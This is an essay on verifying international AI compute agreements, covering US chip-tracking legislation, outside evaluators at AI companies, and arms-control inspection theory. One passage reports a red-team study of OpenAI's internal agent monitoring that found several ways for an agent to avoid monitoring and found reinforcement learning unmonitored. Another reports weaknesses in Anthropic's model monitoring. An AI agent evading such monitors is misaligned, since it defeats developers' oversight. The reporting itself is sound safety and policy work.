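Some Chinese writers are more confident about cryptographic proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is true of some computations, but Ansari places cryptographic proof of a whole training run among the least mature methods.

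The joint paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools they both trust. The test-ban talks suffered from a lack of such shared work when the Soviet delegation rejected secret American earthquake figures that later proved wrong.

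## First resistance to checks on AI chips and AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The first objections to checks on AI chips and AI companies come from two disputes, one over how the United States tracks the chips it exports and the other over what outsiders may see inside American AI companies. Neither dispute involves a treaty between rivals. China has no reason to help enforce American export controls, whose main purpose is to keep chips away from it, and it plays no part in American oversight of American companies. But a treaty would cover many of the same chips and company secrets, so these disputes are early evidence of which checks people accept or fight.

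### Beijing questions Nvidia about the H20

In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to control a device or take data from it. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

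Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches" and explained why it thought both were bad ideas. In its own post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China had other reasons to be hostile. It wanted its companies to rely less on foreign chips, and a good tracking system would expose the smuggling of advanced chips that Washington would not license. Smugglers brought in about $1 billion worth of these chips in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites.

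The worry about future chips was more justified. Transformer is right that the bill before Congress required no kill switch, and that tracking a chip by timing its replies to signals doesn't need one. But the bill ordered a study of ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. A Chinese company that expects to use a chip for years has to consider what a later software update might add. Nvidia would also struggle to prove that a chip contains no hidden control, because a convincing proof would require showing Chinese engineers the design. The objection was partly a pretext, but tracking raised a real question about who controls a chip after its sale.

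### Visits that need Beijing's consent

The United States already checks some exported goods inside China. In an end-use check, an American official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are at the location listed on the export licence and that the buyer is using them as promised. The official has no power to enter a Chinese company's premises. Under an understanding from 2004, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits, so it can delay them.

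In October 2022 the US Commerce Department increased the penalties for delaying a check. If a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, the department would start the process of adding the buyer to a list of companies it could not verify. After another 60 days, it would begin moving the buyer to a second list, which blocks most purchases of American technology. By that December, enough visits had taken place for the department to remove 25 Chinese companies from the first list.

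Beijing therefore let American officials in when refusing would have denied its companies something they wanted. This pressure works only on companies that buy openly, because smugglers have no licence for officials to check. Nvidia has also stopped selling even the H200 to China under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### How the Chip Security Act changed

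Congress wanted a way to find smuggled chips without China's consent. In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with seven colleagues from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The first text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required every advanced AI chip to have some form of location verification before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a further revision for the annual defence bill.

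| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days | One year | One year, in line with a study by the Commerce Department |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, company statements, location signals or others | The same |
| Reports of diverted or tampered chips | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
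| Study of stronger methods | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Stronger methods the department finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the department would have until late July 2027 to finish its first study and until the end of 2027 to issue a final rule. Stronger methods might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, if ever. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. This guess is plausible. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip makers' main American lobby, and other trade groups asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any mandate, and the June text starts with a study of feasibility and cost.

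#### A choice of methods

The three methods in the June text differ in how far the US government must trust the owner of the chips. In an audit, someone counts the chips at the buyer's approved site. In an attestation, which in this bill comes from a company and not from the hardware, the company signs an assurance that all the chips are accounted for. The company must normally be American or a subsidiary of an American one, and must keep the chips under continuous secure control, which would suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad. The third method uses location signals from the chips themselves. The department may choose different methods for different regions and companies.

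Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and not random ones, so an owner could move incriminating objects beforehand. But an export auditor is looking for chips that have gone missing, and an owner cannot hide an absence by removing something. Suppose a buyer with 10,000 chips has sold 200 to smugglers. If an auditor checks 100 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one chip missing is:

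1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The auditor doesn't need to know what the chips were computing. A shell company could still exploit predictable audit dates by receiving a shipment, relabeling it for China and disappearing months before its first audit.

#### What the bill keeps private

The 2025 text directed the department to "prioritize confidentiality" when it imposed stronger methods. The 2026 revision adds cybersecurity to that instruction and calls for flexible rules in countries with strict data laws. It also states that nothing in the law directs the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This addresses much of what Nvidia and Beijing complained about in 2025, but it does not forbid the department from requiring such features.

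The bill's 2025 text ordered a study of "workload verification methods", which check what kind of work a chip is doing. The June 2026 text no longer mentions them, though the department could still study them under a general clause. This deletion matters more for a future treaty, because enforcing limits on training would require workload checks, while catching smugglers doesn't. The bill also exempts chips inside the United States. That makes sense for an export law, but China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that exempted American data centres, just as West Germany and Japan objected to one-sided nuclear inspections.

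The enforcement plans are modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would create extra work for ten Commerce Department employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include a team of inspectors, so companies or hired auditors would presumably do most of the chip counting.

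### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia had told him that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

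Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but other facts support him. Researchers had already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US government could audit where their chips were. Nvidia said it would also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

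The SIA was partly right. Nvidia's tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count of leading AI chips. Customers install it themselves, and most have no reason to cheat. Nobody has shown that such a system would work on millions of chips whose owners are trying to fool it. But the bill also accepts on-site audits, and counting chips in a room is neither new nor infeasible. A draft substitute filed with the U.S. House of Representatives had listed such audits before the committee voted.

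Cost does not explain the resistance well either. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the software update might cost less than $1 million. Location checks would also need 100 to 500 servers around the world at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from selling less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal.

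The industry's more serious worry was that foreign customers would distrust tracked chips and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei instead. The June text includes a waiver to address this. To use it, the government must find that tracking unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security, and that its other export powers have not solved the problem of untracked foreign chips. It must also give Congress a numerical analysis 30 days in advance. This waiver is much narrower than the power Congress gave the president in 1998 to refuse chemical weapons inspections on security grounds.

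#### The defence bill of December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making machines. China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

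Lawmakers and advocates told the press that November's allegations of Chinese espionage involving people close to Nvidia's leadership had made the three bills more likely to pass (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed, though congressional leaders had not released the final text by the next day.

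Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee the same day. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but he now acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia's political position had changed much more since the SIA's letter than its technology had, which suggests that "infeasible" was mostly a pretext for avoiding the bill, though some doubts about tracking at scale were justified.

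### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Location checks reveal little about AI models. AI companies have more to protect when outsiders examine their models and safety systems, yet two of them voluntarily allowed such examinations in the autumn of 2026.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

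In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI gives more organisations access than Anthropic does, but METR's access at Anthropic seems broader. How much OpenAI can hide depends on how widely it defines "confidential", whereas Anthropic has promised to keep its redactions narrow.

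Managed access limits what inspectors see, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI let the evaluators see a great deal and then control what everyone else can read. Seeing more gives the evaluators a better chance of finding problems, but the public has to trust the evaluators' judgment on evidence it cannot see.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it said that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

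Anthropic may have had a sound reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But the examples also bore directly on whether the company's safeguards worked, and a reader who saw only the public evidence would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. METR could still report how the withheld examples affected its conclusion, because Anthropic had no veto. If Anthropic had been able to block the conclusion too, outsiders would not have known that anything was missing.

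Access also led to changes at OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also says that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning, a major kind of training. A visitor who saw only finished models would probably have missed this gap. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

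These arrangements are good evidence that outsiders can work inside an AI company and publish criticism of it, but much weaker evidence about foreign inspectors. The companies chose their evaluators, can negotiate the terms and could presumably end the agreements. METR also does not work for a government trying to build a rival model.

### Evaluators the companies would not choose

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would require AI companies to host government evaluators, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months.

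Anthropic had suggested a milder law before this draft was discussed. In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

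Anthropic's draft is more restrictive about what the government could do next. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The company called these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

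Anthropic has accepted a good deal of inspection while trying to limit the consequences of a bad finding. American diplomats took a similar position on challenge inspections in the chemical weapons talks. The SAFE AI Act would go further than Anthropic's draft on both access and consequences. But its evaluators would work for the American government, so they could look at a company's code and training data without revealing anything to China.

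## Which objections apply to AI compute, and what could answer them

Past refusals of inspectors are a better guide to how governments would react to a rival's inspectors than disputes over chip tracking and AI companies. The leading explanation of those refusals, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), argues that inspections must reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected one, and that often no level of access does both.

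### Enough to reassure, too little to harm

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. Arming and fighting are expensive, so both states would be better off with a deal. Let d be the chance that the inspecting state detects cheating, which rises as inspectors get more access. A deal with inspections needs a level of access that satisfies:

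d_min ≤ d ≤ d_max

If transparency is below d_min, cheating is worth the risk. If it is above d_max, the inspecting state learns so much that it would gain more by using the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. When d_min is higher than d_max, no deal with inspections is possible. When satellites and spies already provide d_min, the two states don't need inspectors.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that a state gains 6 from cheating if undetected and loses 4 if caught. It has no expected gain from cheating when 6 × (1 − d) ≤ 4 × d, so d_min is 60 per cent. Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 4 to the inspecting state, and exploiting what inspectors learn is worth 5 × d. The inspecting state keeps the deal as long as 5 × d ≤ 4, so d_max is 80 per cent. The two sides can agree on any level of access between 60 and 80 per cent.

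Suppose the banned weapons share a base with secret command posts, so the same access reveals twice as much. Exploiting that information is worth 10 × d, and d_max falls to 40 per cent. The inspecting state still needs 60 per cent, so the two states cannot reach a deal, even though both want one and neither has cheated.

Some of the best evidence for this theory comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain resisted inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British officials feared that France, which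 relied on Britain's promise to protect it against Germany, would learn that the promise was worth little.

In Iraq, almost all the visits the government obstructed were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he feared American-backed coups. They also reject the idea that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons, which goes too far given what he told the FBI about his fear of Iran. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

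The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how big the races were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety and did not test the theory on every failed negotiation. The theory explains less about existing agreements, such as why nobody uses challenge inspections. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic change. She argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make adversaries willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification, which would fit the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev.

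Coe and Vaynman's model treats arming purely as a cost, which is its largest gap when applied to AI, because training AI models also earns money and produces things people want. They acknowledge that they leave out restrictions that burden civilian life. An AI agreement would save each side less than an agreement to stop building missiles, so each side would have less reason to keep it.

### Missiles, fermenters and chips

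The technology affects how severe the trade-off is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two scales. One is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

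| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

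Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors.

The need for intrusive inspections of a technology can change over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, and the Americans had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate stressed the differences between the space rockets and the missiles. Satellites improved and the rockets diverged in the same decade, so we can't tell from this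 case which mattered more.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because a system's purpose is hidden in its code and the technology will be used everywhere. They suggest that states restrict the use of AI rather than its possession, although a victim could then respond only after the damage. But AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, which exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only support other weapons. Their forecast also concerns military uses of AI, while a compute threshold applies to the size of a training run, so inspectors enforcing it would not have to tell a military run from a civilian one.

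Daley places large-scale compute between missiles and biotechnology. A large data centre is nearly as easy to find as a missile silo, but the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work, as a fermenter can. Inspectors might also see at least as much unrelated sensitive work there as in a biotechnology plant, because one building may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme.

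Inspecting AI compute will probably become more like inspecting biotechnology. Ansari cites an argument that efficient new models have already made the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations "structurally obsolete", and research showing that models well below such thresholds can be dangerous. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer. If dangerous work fits into smaller installations, inspectors will have to search more places and assess what a model can do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspectors mostly avoid the equivalent question, since sarin has no civilian use.

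### How much checking is enough

In practice, d_min in the example above depends on how officials value successful cheating, so experts cannot simply calculate it. An official who thinks undetected cheating is worth 36 instead of 6 will demand 90 per cent detection instead of 60 per cent.

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) argues that judging whether others are cooperating is itself a political problem. Governments agreed on verification when the most important players wanted a treaty and believed that workable checks would not be too burdensome. Opponents of limits made the real design problems worse to block agreement. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification*, carries the history into the 1990s and finds that American assumptions about verification repeatedly hindered stable agreements. Strict demands can also drive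 away the other side, which New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes as a tension between verifiability and negotiability.

Negotiators of a compute threshold would have to decide the smallest hidden run that inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how soon. Engineers can estimate what each standard would cost but cannot say which one is enough. In testimony quoted by Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty by telling Congress that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

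Daley thinks the secrecy and proof problems would make each other worse in an AI agreement. The inspected state fears what outsiders could infer from its data, so it releases less. The other side becomes less sure of compliance, and opponents use the doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the inspected state's fear. Better AI speeds up this feedback loop, because software that can find a forbidden run in power records may also work out from them when a company will finish its next model. Vaynman had already warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier.

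The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the argument on a real AI negotiation. Governments can also stop the loop. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States accepted inspections that it knew would miss some violations, because they would catch enough.

### The old objections, applied to compute

#### Espionage

The espionage objection is stronger for AI than it was for missiles or chemicals. A trained model is a file, so anyone who copies it has the product, whereas an inspector who sees a missile cannot take it away. Data that looks harmless today may also reveal more to a rival with better software in a few years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists Western fear of Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI inspectorate would more likely consist of American allies without China.

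The risk of espionage depends on the verification method. Counting chips or timing their signals doesn't expose any models, so espionage is a weak reason to refuse those checks. It is a much better reason to refuse to hand over the code and data needed to repeat a training run.

#### Commercial secrecy

The objection that inspections would expose trade secrets is stronger for AI than for nuclear fuel. Nuclear inspectors could follow the uranium through a fuel plant and ignore the secret process beside it, but in a data centre, the training run that inspectors want to check is itself the trade secret. So few companies build leading models that a leak would probably reach a direct competitor. However, AI secrets may not stay valuable for as long, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Companies might agree to reveal some details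 after a delay, though inspectors would need other information sooner to catch a forbidden run before it finished.

AI companies have so far been more open to outsiders than American drug companies were in the 1990s. But they chose those outsiders themselves.

#### Exposing strength or weakness

Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had because the truth might have invited an attack. A shortage of chips is less dangerous to reveal, and outside researchers can already trace most leading AI chips to their owners. China would have a different reason to hide its weaknesses. If American inspectors learned how many advanced chips it had and how well the chips it made itself worked, Washington would know which export controls to tighten.

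Revealing strength could be riskier, because proof of a large lead might frighten a rival more than uncertainty would. Harack and colleagues quote a warning from Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie that if a winner of the AI race began to emerge, fear could lead to conflict, and some states might consider a nuclear response.

#### Targeting

The objection that inspections could help an enemy plan an attack is weaker for commercial data centres than for Iran's enriched uranium. Large data centres are visible from above and cannot be moved, so an enemy can find them without inspectors. Inspectors might still reveal which building housed the most important work and how to cut off its power or cooling. They might also learn about its networks and software, which would help someone sabotage it without an air strike.

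Secret military data centres are closer to the Iranian case, because keeping their location secret may be what protects them. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Nobody has shown that this would work.

#### Futility

The strength of this objection depends on how much access the verifier has. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation an operator could run without contradicting its power readings. On Nvidia A100 chips, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent of the declared machines' capacity. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under tight restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

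A data centre that needs 29 days at full capacity for a forbidden run could complete five such runs a year with 41 per cent of its capacity, but none with 5.9 per cent. Ten such data centres sharing the work could still complete seven runs a year using 5.9 per cent of their capacity. If a government allowed only power meters and then objected that verification was futile, its own restrictions would be the cause of the problem.

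Other weaknesses would remain even with good access. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater would choose whichever method was least likely to be detected, such as using a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the claim that outsiders can find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips rests on a single analysis, and researchers have done too little work on deliberate concealment.

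AI also poses a problem that the test-ban negotiators did not face. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model with the same capabilities, so an agreement with a fixed compute threshold could fail to prevent dangerous models even if inspectors detected every violation.

#### Unfair burden

West Germany and Japan objected to inspections that their nuclear-armed competitors did not have to accept. An agreement between the United States and China could remove that complaint by applying the same rules to both. But the same rules would affect the two countries differently, because a common limit would stop the leader first, and China would have to open its data centres to a country that refuses to sell it the best chips. Countries that host foreign data centres might also have to admit inspectors, even if they own no leading models.

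The United States could offer easier access to chips in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace sweeping export bans with narrower rules. Inspections would then help China buy chips, much as nuclear safeguards helped countries buy civilian nuclear technology. This would give Beijing a better reason to accept inspections than a promise of equal treatment.

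#### False accusation

Automated monitoring makes this objection stronger, because software that watches thousands of chips will raise false alarms. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that inspectors never accuse an honest state, but they note that a higher chance of false alarms makes a deal harder to sustain. In the earlier example, if an honest state had a one-in-five chance of being punished anyway, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 60 to 68 per cent.

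An honest operator could clear itself by revealing its code and data, but that would expose its secrets. American officials raised the same objection to biological inspections in 2001. A facility that could check the code privately would largely answer this objection. An automatic alarm is also at least less insulting than an accusation from a rival government.

#### Data passed to allies

Russia feared that European governments would pass photographs from their Open Skies flights to Washington. Governments that inspect AI compute might also pass what they learn to their own companies. An official who learned how a foreign developer trained its best model would be under pressure to share the method with domestic developers, some of which also work for the armed forces.

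The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bind verification staff to confidentiality, with criminal penalties for leaks. The penalties might deter someone from selling secrets, but they would do little to stop someone whose own government ordered the leak and controlled the prosecutors. The objection that staff could leak secrets is weaker for verification methods that release only a yes-or-no answer, because staff would have little to pass on.

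### When one side expects to win

Safer inspections can only help if both governments want an agreement. Daley's main example is a modest agreement in which the United States and China warn each other of large training runs without limiting them. A country that is behind would welcome such warnings, but a leading country that expected to stay dominant would lose by giving them, so it would refuse the agreement no matter how well inspectors protected its secrets.

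In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections reveal nothing harmful, no temptation to cheat is large enough to rule out a deal, because the rival can offer the leader enough concessions to make restraint worthwhile. In practice, the rival might have nothing to offer worth as much as lasting dominance. The leader's restraint might also let the rival catch up, which would give it less reason to keep making concessions.

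A state that leads in AI could still have reasons to accept inspections. Harack and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a country about to acquire an overwhelming weapon might want to renounce it, to keep a desperate enemy from striking first. Leading states can also be wrong about how long their advantage will last. Three years after the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead will last.

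A government that expected to win would probably not say so. It would complain that inspections would enable espionage or be futile, as governments have before, and then reject every arrangement that dealt with the complaint.

### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main remedy for collateral information is a design requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test what leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records.

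Even an imperfect filter could allow a deal. In the example where no deal was possible, inspections gave the other side information worth 10 × d. A filter that cut this to 6 × d would raise d_max from 40 to 67 per cent, above the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating.

So far the evidence is thin. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, none of them against a hostile state. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would be a much larger filter. The verifier would want to keep some tests secret so that the operator could not prepare for them, but a secret test might be a program for stealing information. Harack and colleagues want more work on ways to prove that a hidden test does only what its owner claims, though they accept that these methods may never be perfect.

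Also, only information that inspectors collect through the agreed system can be filtered. Intelligence agencies would still draw conclusions from everything else they could find.

### Testing before negotiating

Joint tests could settle some technical arguments before governments commit to a position. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants similar work for AI in short cycles, because twenty years would be far too long. It could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises, and would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

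The testers would agree beforehand what kind of cheater they were trying to catch, disclose who paid for the work and publish their margins of error. A trusted panel would handle anything that might teach others how to cheat. An opponent who later claimed that a trick defeated the whole system would have to dispute a shared result. The test-ban negotiators had no shared result in 1959, when they argued over secret American earthquake data.

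Joint tests would not make a reluctant government want a treaty. They would also reveal something about each country's chips and methods, so the first tests would probably have to use older hardware and unimportant models. But they are cheap compared with an inspection system, and they require less of a suspicious government than any other proposed answer.

### Who should inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and on an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent. Treaties with more members relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses that protected national satellites and sensors from interference were in two-party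 treaties.

They therefore argue that an AI treaty with many members needs a new inspectorate, organised like the chemical weapons body. It would mainly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and visit sites where something looked wrong. It would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.

The figures show which provisions negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether they worked, and they give more weight to treaties with many detailed provisions. They support a neutral body for a treaty with many members. For an agreement between the United States and China, they suggest that the two would inspect each other, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accordingly gives each country its own verification effort.

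Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by learning everything and reporting only whether a state complied. Each side would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, the way American intelligence infiltrated the inspectorate in Iraq.

Recruitment would add to that worry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI company would be an obvious next employer for an AI inspector, and it might be a competitor of the company under inspection.

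### Automatic triggers and agreed quotas

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers that would start an inspection whenever computing activity looked unusual. Unlike a challenge inspection, this would not require a government to make an accusation.

But someone would have to decide what counts as unusual. If the threshold were too low, inspectors would spend their time on false alarms, and if it were too high, a cheater could learn to stay just below it. A hidden data centre that reports no data would not trigger an alert at all. The host would also have to admit the inspectors, which North Korea refused to do in 1993. Daley would set the consequences of a significant breach in advance, starting with closer inspection and escalating to loss of market access. That would make refusal less attractive, but only if other governments imposed the penalties.

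Quotas have a better record of use, as under New START, because a visit under a quota doesn't imply an accusation. A quota also limits how much the inspected state has to reveal in a year. The usual objection is that the number is arbitrary, as in the dispute over whether a test ban should allow three visits or seven. Joint tests could at least show how much protection each number of visits would provide.

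Triggers and quotas would work better together than separately. An alarm could entitle inspectors to use one of a fixed number of visits. Inspectors would then have to save their visits for the most suspicious cases, and the host would know the maximum number it could face. That number would need regular revision, because larger data centres would finish a forbidden run sooner and leave inspectors less time to catch it.
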